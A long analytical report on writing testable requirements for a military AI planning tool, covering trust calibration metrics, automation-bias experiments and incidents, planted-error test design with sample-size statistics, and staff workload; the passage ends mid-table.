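The FAA was firmer about testing. Representative users must try automation in a realistic environment before it goes into service, to ensure that their performance does not suffer and their workload does not rise. The tests must also cover the automation's failure modes. Testers therefore have a threshold, though not a numerical one, because results with the new system must be no worse than before.

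An Army program can copy clauses from a civil aviation standard into its specification, even though the standard does not bind it, then change "should" to "shall" and add the missing thresholds. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, similarly turns research findings into general requirements that programs can tailor. It reports that military acquisition was not applying research on human-automation interaction systematically. The requirements cover ten themes, including calibrated trust, predictability and directing attention. Program offices can start from this wording even where MIL-STD-1472 has none.

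### Fixed criteria for changing software

One objection to adding such clauses to MIL-STD-1472 is that fixed design criteria suit hardware but not software that changes often. A console may stay much the same for twenty years, and lettering that was large enough in 2020 will still be large enough in 2030. The supplier of the planning tool, however, might replace its language model several times in a year. Revisions F and G of the standard were more than twelve years apart, and G and H more than eight, so programs would be buying different models by the time a committee agreed on criteria for today's.

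Some clauses in Section 5.17 support this view. The section includes a group of rules for "portlets", the small panels in a style of web portal popular in the 2000s, and recommends no more than seven to a page. The FAA's chapter has also aged in places. It advises against decision aids for "cognitive tasks in which humans excel", giving generalising and adapting to novel situations as examples. That advice reflected the software of 2003, and a program office would be unwise to use it to divide work between staff officers and a current language model.

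The objection is much weaker against criteria based on what a person needs to know. The major needs the date of the bridge report no matter which model wrote the ranking. The FAA's clause on newly available information is more than twenty years old, but it applies to the river crossing better than anything in section 5.17.

Evidence of compliance goes out of date much faster than a criterion of this kind. Astro UXDS's ratings apply to one version on one day. If the planning tool passes a test in March and the supplier changes the model in September, the March result is only weak evidence that the tool still complies. The program can keep the criterion and require a new test after each change, just as software engineers rerun a fixed set of checks on every new version.

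Tests that need a dozen majors and a panel of expert reviewers are harder to repeat than a test of a progress indicator. A program that updates its software monthly could use a set of planning problems with known flaws, including a damaged bridge, to check automatically how often each new version misses them. That would measure the software's errors but not whether officers notice them, so the program would still need sessions with staff officers after larger changes. The contract would have to define what counts as a larger change, because the supplier may regard a new model as routine maintenance.

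## Trust calibration as a measurable requirement

A program that specifies trust as a requirement can easily make the mistake of asking for more of it. Vendors want users to trust their products more, and the department has sometimes described its own aim similarly. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues note in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI includes a tenet to "ensure warfighter trust" through training, testing and user feedback. More trust would not have helped the major in the river crossing, who needed to doubt the ranking enough to open the newer report on the bridge.

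Too little trust can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) tells designers to aim for "appropriate trust rather than greater trust".

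The department's Chief Digital and AI Office took the same position in its 2024 testing guidance, which also defines calibrated trust as reliance that matches performance. The office advises testers to measure this across different conditions and with experienced users. Both pieces of advice matter for the planning tool because its performance depends on how recent the intelligence is, and an officer using it for the first time can judge it only by its reputation.

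DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, also lists calibrated trust among the areas that programs should test to avoid costly rework. Programs still have to decide how to measure it.

### Asking people whether they trust the system

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, developed the nine-item Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four items cover how well users understand the system, and five cover how well they think it performs. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that researchers could previously gauge trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. In studies with military-affiliated and civilian samples, TOAST scores predicted scores on related psychological measures.

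That makes TOAST a reasonable measure of trust but a poor requirement on its own. A contract that required a high average score would reward a vendor for a persuasive product, whether or not the product deserved users' trust. The score is more useful for diagnosis. If a staff accepts bad plans and also reports that it doesn't understand the tool, that lack of understanding may be what the program needs to fix.

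General questionnaires may also miss what soldiers worry about in combat. Mezzacappa and colleagues, at a US Army weapons laboratory, tried to write a better questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a table-top wargame to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They asked soldiers about matters such as avoiding friendly fire, and had them compare the AI with a "battle buddy". Their statistical analysis of the answers found four factors, but one made little sense as a component of trust. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed confusing questions that covered two things at once.

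*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which varied the features of a hypothetical AI system to see which ones affected their trust. The results could help a program predict whether officers will welcome a tool, but a survey like this doesn't show what the same officers would do if they received a bad recommendation and had forty minutes to check it.

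### Counting what people accept

To measure reliance, a tester must record whether each recommendation was right and whether the user accepted it. Suppose two staffs each work through the same 200 recommendations from the planning tool, and a panel of experts judges 160 right and 40 wrong. Staff A accepts 144 of the right recommendations and 28 of the wrong ones, while Staff B accepts 152 and 20.

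The table includes the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls "false trust".

| Measure | Formula | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall acceptance | Accepted ÷ all recommendations | 172/200 = 86% | 172/200 = 86% |
| Acceptance of right advice | Right and accepted ÷ all right | 144/160 = 90% | 152/160 = 95% |
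| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong and accepted ÷ all wrong | 28/40 = 70% | 20/40 = 50% |
| False trust | Wrong and accepted ÷ all accepted | 28/172 = 16% | 20/172 = 12% |
| Correct judgments | (Right and accepted + wrong and rejected) ÷ all | 156/200 = 78% | 172/200 = 86% |

Both staffs accept 86 per cent of the tool's recommendations, so a requirement based on overall reliance would not distinguish between them, even though staff B catches 20 of the 40 errors and staff A only 12. Staff A would have judged slightly more recommendations correctly by accepting them all, since 80 per cent were correct.

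False trust is a flawed requirement because it falls when the tool improves, even if the staff is no more careful. If the tool were right 190 times in 200 and staff A still accepted 90 per cent of right advice and 70 per cent of wrong advice, its false trust would drop from 16 per cent to about 4. The acceptance rates for right and wrong advice don't change automatically with the tool's accuracy, so they are better candidates for a contract.

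Now suppose that half of the 200 recommendations rested on fresh intelligence and half on stale.

| Intelligence | Right recommendations | Accepted by staff A | Accepted by staff B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (100 recommendations) | 95 | 86 | 97 |
| Stale (100 recommendations) | 65 | 86 | 75 |

A tester can compute a calibration gap for each condition by subtracting the percentage of recommendations that were right from the percentage the staff accepted. Staff A has a gap of minus 9 points on fresh intelligence, where it relies on the tool too little, and plus 21 on stale intelligence, where it relies on the tool too much. Staff B's gaps are plus 2 and plus 10. Both staffs have a gap of 6 points over all 200 recommendations, which hides these differences, so the advice to measure across conditions is essential to the definition.

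A requirement needs to set acceptance rates for right and wrong advice within each condition, as well as the gap, because a staff could achieve a gap of zero in every condition without telling right advice from wrong. If it drew lots to accept 65 of the 100 stale recommendations, its acceptance rate would match the tool's accuracy exactly, but on average it would still accept about 23 of the 35 wrong ones.

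A stricter method also records what people think before they see the advice. Researchers then calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

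*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports these rates for dermatologists. They switched to the AI's correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10 per cent) and kept their own correct answer in 487 of 569 (86 per cent). A tester who measured only resistance to bad advice would have rated them highly, even though they ignored most of the AI's useful corrections.

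The method works better for diagnosis or target identification than for planning. The major would have to write a course of action before opening the tool, which is the work the Army bought the tool to save. A program could instead ask the major for a smaller commitment, such as a preferred crossing site chosen after a quick look at the map.

### The MITRE requirements

McDermott and colleagues, including an Air Force Research Laboratory researcher, wrote MITRE's calibrated-trust requirements as "shall" statements. Several would have helped in the river crossing. The system must let users view its information sources, state how certain those sources are, and show when information was last updated. It must also convey the assumptions behind its calculations and give some insight into how it reached a recommendation.

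The most useful clause for calibration requires the system to show users how reliable it is in different contexts, so that they learn when they can rely on it, when it needs closer oversight, and when its performance is unacceptable. The guide's example is a targeting system that notifies its user that it is 99 per cent accurate in identifying targets over land but misses 22 per cent of targets over water. A planning tool could carry a similar notice about stale intelligence, provided someone had measured how such intelligence affects the tool's reliability.

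To find the conditions that matter, the guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role. It suggests asking whether they know of conditions in which their current system gives unreliable information. McDermott and colleagues used the method with Army battalion staff on an automated tool for planning and carrying out missions, a case close to the division's.

The clauses vary in how easily they could be verified as contract requirements. An inspector can check whether a screen shows the date of the last update, but "minimize false alarms" has no threshold, and a requirement that faults be "predictable" would be hard to apply to a language model. The guide's evaluation form asks users to rate how well a system helps them calibrate trust as high, medium or low, and to explain the rating, which again measures opinion.

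Most of the clauses describe what the product must display rather than how its users must perform. A contractor could meet every one of McDermott and colleagues' clauses and still deliver a tool whose users accept 70 per cent of its errors. Recent results are mixed on whether the displays change what people accept.

### Cadets and an aircraft-recognition task

The best evidence on reliance from a military sample comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

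In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Among trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that testing was still under way. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases after the reassuring description and 4.6 per cent after the cautious one. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate after each, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibration among the cadets.

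That interpretation is generous, because the experiment paired each description with right and wrong advice at random, so the description did not indicate whether a given recommendation was correct. The cadets responded sensibly to a statement about testing, but they would probably have responded the same way to a false one. The program office or the vendor will supply such statements for the planning tool, so the accuracy of the statements matters as much as the staff's willingness to heed them.

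The experiment can't isolate the effect of training either. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but they also scored higher than the civilians in the practice rounds (77 per cent against 52) and took part three years later, when AI tools were far more common.

The measured rate of rejecting AI advice depends on which trials are counted. The paper reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, supposedly counting only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But its 516 cadet trials roughly match the number 236 cadets would have had across all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes many cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch. A test plan should define agreement, rejection and switching separately before anyone collects data.

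### Explanations and confidence displays

Programs often treat explanations as a remedy for poor calibration. Palod and colleagues tested this with high-school graduates, using difficult science and mathematics problems. They chose people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer themselves, which is roughly the position of a major with too little time to check. The study had five groups of 25. Each participant judged eight language-model answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

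| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

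The planning tool's justification amounts to an argument in favour of its answer. Such an argument raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent, but it raised acceptance of right answers by much more, so false trust fell. The one-sided explanation would therefore have been an improvement under a contract with a threshold for false trust, but a setback under one with a threshold for accepting wrong advice. The rate of accepting wrong advice is the safer measure for a decision that could put a brigade on a damaged bridge.

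Only the arguments for and against clearly improved both rates. The result is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The remedy is easy to try, though. The planning tool could show the strongest reason against each course of action beside the reason for it, and a tester could compare versions with and without the opposing reason.

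Other experiments found explanations more helpful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They got 48.5 per cent right with the AI's prediction alone and 72.5 per cent right with explanations from a language model. They also recovered from wrong predictions most often with those explanations, though still less than half the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. This supports requiring the tool to cite particular reports in its justification, since a reader can check a dated report faster than a general argument.

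Explanations sometimes have little effect on reliance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a scheduling aid welcomed explanations and looked at them, but accepted no more or less of its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a fact-checking system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanations. People's confidence and self-reported reliance were similar in all three groups.

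Explanations can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 at baseline to 3.90 with the fullest explanation, although confidence tracked accuracy slightly better in that condition than in the others. When a staff briefs a bad plan more confidently, the commander has less reason to question it.

Even when a confidence label of 80 per cent is accurate, the major can't tell from it which two plans in ten are bad. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which, for this reason, confidence scores improved the calibration of trust but not decisions. The LSAT experiment had a similar result. Showing people probabilities raised their recovery rate on wrong predictions from 27.5 to 35.0 per cent but cut their agreement with right ones from 62.5 to 55.0 per cent, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

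*Engaging with AI* (2025) reported more favourable results for confidence displays, which led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But displaying the AI's past performance led people to rely on it more even when it was wrong, which is a problem for the MITRE guide because it calls for interfaces to provide information about performance. A single track record may encourage general trust, whereas the guide's land-and-water example shows users where to be careful. A program that adopts the clause should require performance figures for each condition.

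Another approach is to use a person's trust rating to choose which explanation to show next. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language-model assistant gave supporting explanations to people who reported low trust and counter-explanations to people who reported high trust. Under-reliance in the low-trust group fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent, and over-reliance in the high-trust group fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent. The Army might hesitate to field software that gives officers more reasons to accept its advice when they doubt it, particularly if their doubts are sound.

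Few of these experiments match the conditions that the Chief Digital and AI Office recommends. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and Palod and colleagues planned for about 20. Participants had little chance to learn where the AI tended to fail, and calibration in the field depends on that knowledge. The results can help a program choose designs to test, but they can't establish that experienced staff officers will rely on the planning tool appropriately.

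### Obstacles to a fair test

Judging whether trust is calibrated requires knowing how well the system performs. Performance is easy to measure when the system identifies aircraft with known silhouettes, but much harder when it proposes plans that no one will carry out. Expert reviewers may disagree about whether a planned crossing would have worked, and a plan can fail through bad luck or succeed despite poor reasoning. The review panel should therefore record its verdicts before it learns what the staff chose, and the test report should state how often reviewers disagreed.

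Good systems are also harder to test because they make fewer errors. Even a gap as large as the one between staff A and staff B, who caught 12 and 20 errors, could arise by chance more than one time in twenty if both staffs were equally careful. If the tool were right 95 per cent of the time, testers would need about 800 recommendations to see 40 errors. At forty minutes each, one staff would need more than 500 hours. Testers can raise the error rate artificially, but people who see a wrong answer half the time will become warier than users of a good tool would be.

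Sessions with officers need to measure calibration again after a model update, because the staff formed its habits on the earlier version. Suppose an update raises the tool's accuracy on stale intelligence from 65 to 90 per cent. Staff B still accepts 75 recommendations in 100, so it now relies on the tool too little. If the update had made the tool worse, Staff B would be relying on it far too much.

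The rules of the test can hide reliance altogether. If the test plan tells every staff to use the tool and brief its top-ranked course of action, acceptance will be 100 per cent whatever the officers think. Heavy pressure to finish can have nearly the same effect. Kahn and colleagues raise a related possibility for real operations, that standing procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An error would then be the organisation's rather than the individual officer's, but a tester who recorded only acceptances could not tell which it was.

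To observe reliance, testers have to give the staff a real alternative to the tool. The major must be free to reject all four plans, use the old planning method or ask for more time, without losing marks for not using the tool. Testers should then record which option the major chose, which reports the major opened, and whether the major checked more carefully when the tool was more likely to be wrong.

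## Automation bias and how a test could detect it

A test for automation bias has to include advice that the testers know is wrong, so that they can see whether the staff accept it. The overall acceptance rate is not enough, because a staff can accept plans at a rate that matches the tool's accuracy and still accept every bad one.

### How the bias develops

In the river crossing, the problem begins when the major sees the tool's ranking before forming a view of the crossing sites, so all the major's later reasoning starts from the northern bridge. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns of the same problem in nuclear safety reviews. Reviewers who routinely see AI output before making an independent judgment gradually come to review differently, and they find the change hard to notice.

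Accepting the ranking also takes only seconds, while comparing every report with every plan would take more than the forty minutes available. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis shows that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load.

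Past accuracy then makes checking seem pointless. If a planning tool has been right on nineteen nights out of twenty, a user who checked it thoroughly every night would have found nothing wrong on nineteen of them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from driving. In 2016 Tesla's then president tested the company's Autopilot and admitted to missing exits while "immersed in emails or calls". A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate planning tool could therefore make its users worse at catching the errors that remain.

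Automation bias may lead to errors of commission or omission. Stein attributes errors of omission to people treating a system's silence as evidence, even when it reflects only the limits of what the system can detect. The planning tool's screen would look the same whether the tool had found no damage to the bridge or had never used the report.

Language models probably strengthen automation bias, because they give fluent reasons for their advice and their mistakes tend to be plausible. Officers may also have a motive to defer. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly because they can share the blame with it.

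### Patriot and Aegis

In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems with similar functions. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Crews can identify targets by hand, let the system pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire automatically unless a person intervenes.

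During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, a Patriot battery was misidentified as an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training relied on "rote drills". Crews also knew of Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. Yet in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the decision to engage a misidentified target.

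Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the service's work on operator vigilance after the Patriot incidents, blames them on a mix of human and machine failures (Hawley, 2017). The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005 and also faulted Patriot's displays, software and operating rules.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. But human control has failed too. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing nearly 300 people, after its crew reported that the plane was descending when the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing.

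A few accidents in different wars cannot show how much the Army's default mode or training contributed. But the comparison is a reason to include the unit's standing orders and normal training in the test, since operators using the same software could miss its errors at a different rate under different rules.

### Experiments on civilians and soldiers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the experiment that the West Point researchers later repeated with cadets. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did the same aircraft-recognition task ten times, with advice that was randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

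The study's hypothesis was that people with a little knowledge of AI would rely on it most. The table shows the estimated probability that a person switched answers after AI advice.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

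The pattern fits the prediction, but the measure is broader than automation bias because it also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the upper end of the knowledge scale.

Skill also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect practice scores. This is partly sensible, because someone who is bad at recognising aircraft has more to gain from advice.

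The West Point study improved on the measure by analysing wrong advice separately. Neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow the wrong advice. The analysis covered only 870 trials and tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a peak at intermediate levels of background or trust. Still, it gives a program no reason to assume that officers who know more about AI will catch more of its errors. The cadets also switched about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), which suggests that much of the switching was deference to advice of any kind.

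Other military studies have found little sign of automation bias. Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets act as gunners of a remote weapon, watching video clips and deciding whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. But a phone, camera or weapon was often visible in the picture, so the cadets could check a label at a glance, which the major cannot do.

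*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports on a much larger sample. According to its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments. The researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to follow the machine, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes less readily when the AI supplied the information than when intelligence officers did, but that more detailed information closed this gap.

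The Israeli result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice. However, comparing approval rates by source can't show how many wrong recommendations people would accept, because participants could prefer human advice and still approve most of the AI's mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A program therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured in an aircraft-recognition game applies to staff planning, and has to measure its own.

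### Where the rules mention automation bias

The interface rules in Directive 3000.09, the planning elements in Instruction 5000.95 and section 5.17 of MIL-STD-1472 do not mention automation bias. The nearest Pentagon wording is in MIL-STD-46855A, which makes an analysis of human error optional. The FAA comes closer because it warns about complacency and overlooked errors.

The US-led 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, names automation bias as a risk. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it says states should train personnel to understand AI systems well enough "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The sentence recommends training and sets no measure, so it places no duty on the company that designs the screen. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025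 goes further by calling for measures to "detect" the bias as well as mitigate it.

### Planting errors in the advice

To detect it, testers can give officers output that looks like the tool's normal work but contains a known error, then record what they do. A contract for the planning tool might include this requirement:

> When the first-ranked plan contains a fault from the agreed list, staff officers shall identify the fault in more than 90 per cent of cases, demonstrated with 95 per cent confidence in forty-minute sessions.

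The agreed list might include an outdated bridge report, a route that is too long for the available fuel, and an enemy unit missing from the map. Testers should take most of the faults from mistakes the tool has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Officers must also be able to find the evidence that exposes each fault. Kahn and colleagues analyzed only the easier rounds because the harder ones completely hid one of the aircraft's distinguishing features.

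Tests for commission errors and omission errors need different faults. In a commission trial, the tool lists the bridge as able to carry tanks, although a newer report contradicts this. In an omission trial, the tool leaves out a minefield on the approach road, and the testers record whether anyone finds the report that mentions it. The West Point experiment couldn't measure omission errors because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

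An officer who picked one of the four plans at random would avoid the flawed one three times in four, so the scoring should require the officer to identify the fault. The contract also needs a minimum acceptance rate for sound plans, because otherwise a staff could pass by finding fault with every plan.

A comparison group without the tool would show how much of the problem the tool causes. If 8 per cent of officers working from maps and reports overlook the damaged bridge, and 20 per cent of those using the tool do, the tool accounts for 12 percentage points. That difference is a better estimate of automation bias than the full 20 per cent, although the full figure matters to the brigade.

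### How many errors and how many officers

If officers miss a proportion *p* of errors, and each error is an independent trial, the probability that they catch all *n* errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, the probability of catching 28 out of 28 is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 per cent, and the probability of catching 29 out of 29 is 4.7 per cent. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely. If officers catch all 29 errors, testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent.

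The same calculation gives the number of planted errors needed for other limits, and for tests that allow a miss or two.

| Misses allowed | To show a miss rate below 20% | Below 10% | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

The program has to choose a cell before the test. If it starts with 29 errors, sees one miss and then adds 17 more errors to reach 46, the result no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

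The smallest test is also hard to pass. Officers with a true miss rate of 2 per cent, far better than the requirement, would catch all 29 errors only 56 per cent of the time. In a test with 61 errors and two misses allowed, they would pass 88 per cent of the time, so a contractor might well prefer to pay for the longer test. Even the West Point cadets' results would not have met the requirement. Their estimated miss rate was 8.3 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

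All these figures assume independent trials, but 29 trials with the same officer are not independent. Suppose one officer in five never checks the tool's work and the other four catch every error, so that the miss rate across the force is 20 per cent. If the testers give one randomly chosen officer all 29 planted errors, they have an 80 per cent chance of picking a careful officer and recording a perfect score. If they give one error to each of 29 officers, the chance of a perfect score is about 0.2 per cent.

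Most officers are less extreme, but a person who misses one error is more likely than average to miss the next. Statisticians often allow for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With five errors per officer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. As a rough guide, the test would need 64 errors spread across 13 officers to provide as much information as 29 independent trials. Kahn and colleagues similarly allowed for this correlation by grouping each participant's trials in their analysis.

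Officers who work together also influence each other. If five of them discuss the plan and one spots the damaged pier, that counts as one catch by one staff, not five. Using the damaged bridge 29 times would also be a mistake, because it would show little about whether officers notice missing fuel or a missing enemy unit.

### Officers who expect planted errors

People check more carefully when they know a test contains planted errors. Dobos and colleagues told their cadets that the labels could be inaccurate, and they suggest this warning as one reason the cadets seemed to ignore the labels. The review by Lyell and Coiera is consistent with this, since aids with varying accuracy produced fewer errors of this kind. A test with many planted errors could therefore make officers look more vigilant than they would be after six uneventful months with the tool.

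Keeping the errors rare makes the test more realistic but much longer. With one planted error in every twenty recommendations, 29 errors would require 580 recommendations. If 29 officers divided these equally, each would review 20, which would take more than 13 hours at forty minutes each. A program could spread those hours over routine exercises. It could also compare a small group that sees rare errors with a larger group that sees frequent ones, and use the difference to judge how much the shorter test overstates the staff's ability to catch errors.

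The first planted error each officer meets is probably the most informative, because anyone who catches one will be more suspicious afterwards. Testers can warn officers that the tool, like any such tool, sometimes makes mistakes, without revealing when or how often. After the test, they should explain which errors they planted, so that nobody leaves with a false idea of the tool's accuracy. They should keep planted errors out of live operations, where a missed one could kill people.

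### Countermeasures and their costs

**Making a judgment first.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the West Point cadets all decided first, so their results may understate how often people follow bad advice when a tool shows its answer immediately. The major could spend five minutes choosing a crossing site from the map before opening the ranking, but that would use an eighth of the available time and could make the major slower to accept a good correction. The dermatologists described earlier also recorded an answer first and ignored most of the AI's useful corrections.

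**Showing alternatives.** In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points, but the difference may be due to chance. The planning tool already shows four plans, but all four may depend on the same outdated report. A useful alternative would have to draw on different evidence or argue against the northern bridge. Varying the presentation can backfire. In NIU (2023), a study from the US National Intelligence University, self-described non-experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time.

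*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it when it isn't. This favours giving the major links to dated reports rather than another paragraph of justification, although the links require some engineering work and screen space.

A second officer can catch errors that the first misses. If each misses 20 per cent of errors and they work independently, both will miss the same error only 4 per cent of the time. The gain shrinks if they read the same screen or if each assumes the other has checked. Adding a second officer also requires another qualified person on the night shift.

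**Training.** Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users and possibly requalification when a system changes. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of training on automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI might even increase reliance, though they compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. Practice on the tool's actual mistakes seems more promising, since it would teach officers where to look. But officers who have trained on the damaged bridge can no longer be fairly tested on whether they would notice it, so the program needs separate sets of faults for training and testing.

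## Workload and the time left to judge

Most countermeasures to automation bias take time, and an officer with only forty minutes will skip some of them. A well-trained, sceptical staff can still brief a bad plan because nobody had time to open the newer report.

People with too much to do shorten or drop tasks. Checking is easy to drop because skipping it has no visible effect and doesn't delay the briefing. Overloaded people also tend to search less widely. The major might open only the reports the tool cites and miss the one about the damaged pier.

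Performance also suffers when people have too little to do. An officer watching a silent screen for three hours gradually loses track of where the units are and which roads are open. When a recommendation appears, the officer has to rebuild that picture before judging the recommendation. The FAA's twenty-minute limit on pure monitoring guards against lapses in attention, but it doesn't give the officer practice in tracking the situation. One night shift can have hours of quiet and then six recommendations in ten minutes, even though its average workload looks comfortable.

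### Work that the tool creates

The planning tool does most of the drafting but creates other work for the staff. Someone has to write the request, then rewrite it when the first set of plans needs more fuel than the division has. If a second run ranks the southern crossing first, the major has to find out whether the reports have changed or only the tool's answer. If the intelligence section uses another tool that rates the bridge differently, someone has to reconcile the two ratings. Someone also has to watch for reports that arrive after the tool has ranked the plans. A function allocation that lists only drafting, ranking, checking and choosing leaves all of this work unassigned, so whoever is closest to the screen will probably end up doing it.

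The time savings and the extra work may fall to different people. Suppose four captains each save three hours of drafting, while the major takes on the 96-minute audit from the earlier task analysis. The staff as a whole saves more than ten hours, so a program that reported only total hours saved would record a success, even though the one officer responsible for catching errors has less than half the time the job needs.

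### Questionnaires and secondary tasks

The best-known workload measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a task, people rate six factors from 0 to 100. In the full version they also compare the factors two at a time, in 15 pairs, and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a factor becomes its weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average. The major's answers might look like this:

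| Factor | Rating | Times picked | Rating × times picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
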